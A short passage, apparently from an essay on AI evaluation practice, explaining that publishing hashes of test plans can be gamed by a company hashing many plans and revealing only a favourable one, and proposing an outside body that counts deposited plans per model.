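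A hash proves only that a file existed at a certain time and hasn't changed. A company could publish the hashes of ten different plans under different names, and later reveal only the one that suits its results. To prevent this, the company could deposit its plans with an outside body that discloses how many it received for each model. That body wouldn't have to understand the tests or even read the plans, so it could count them without learning anything dangerous.
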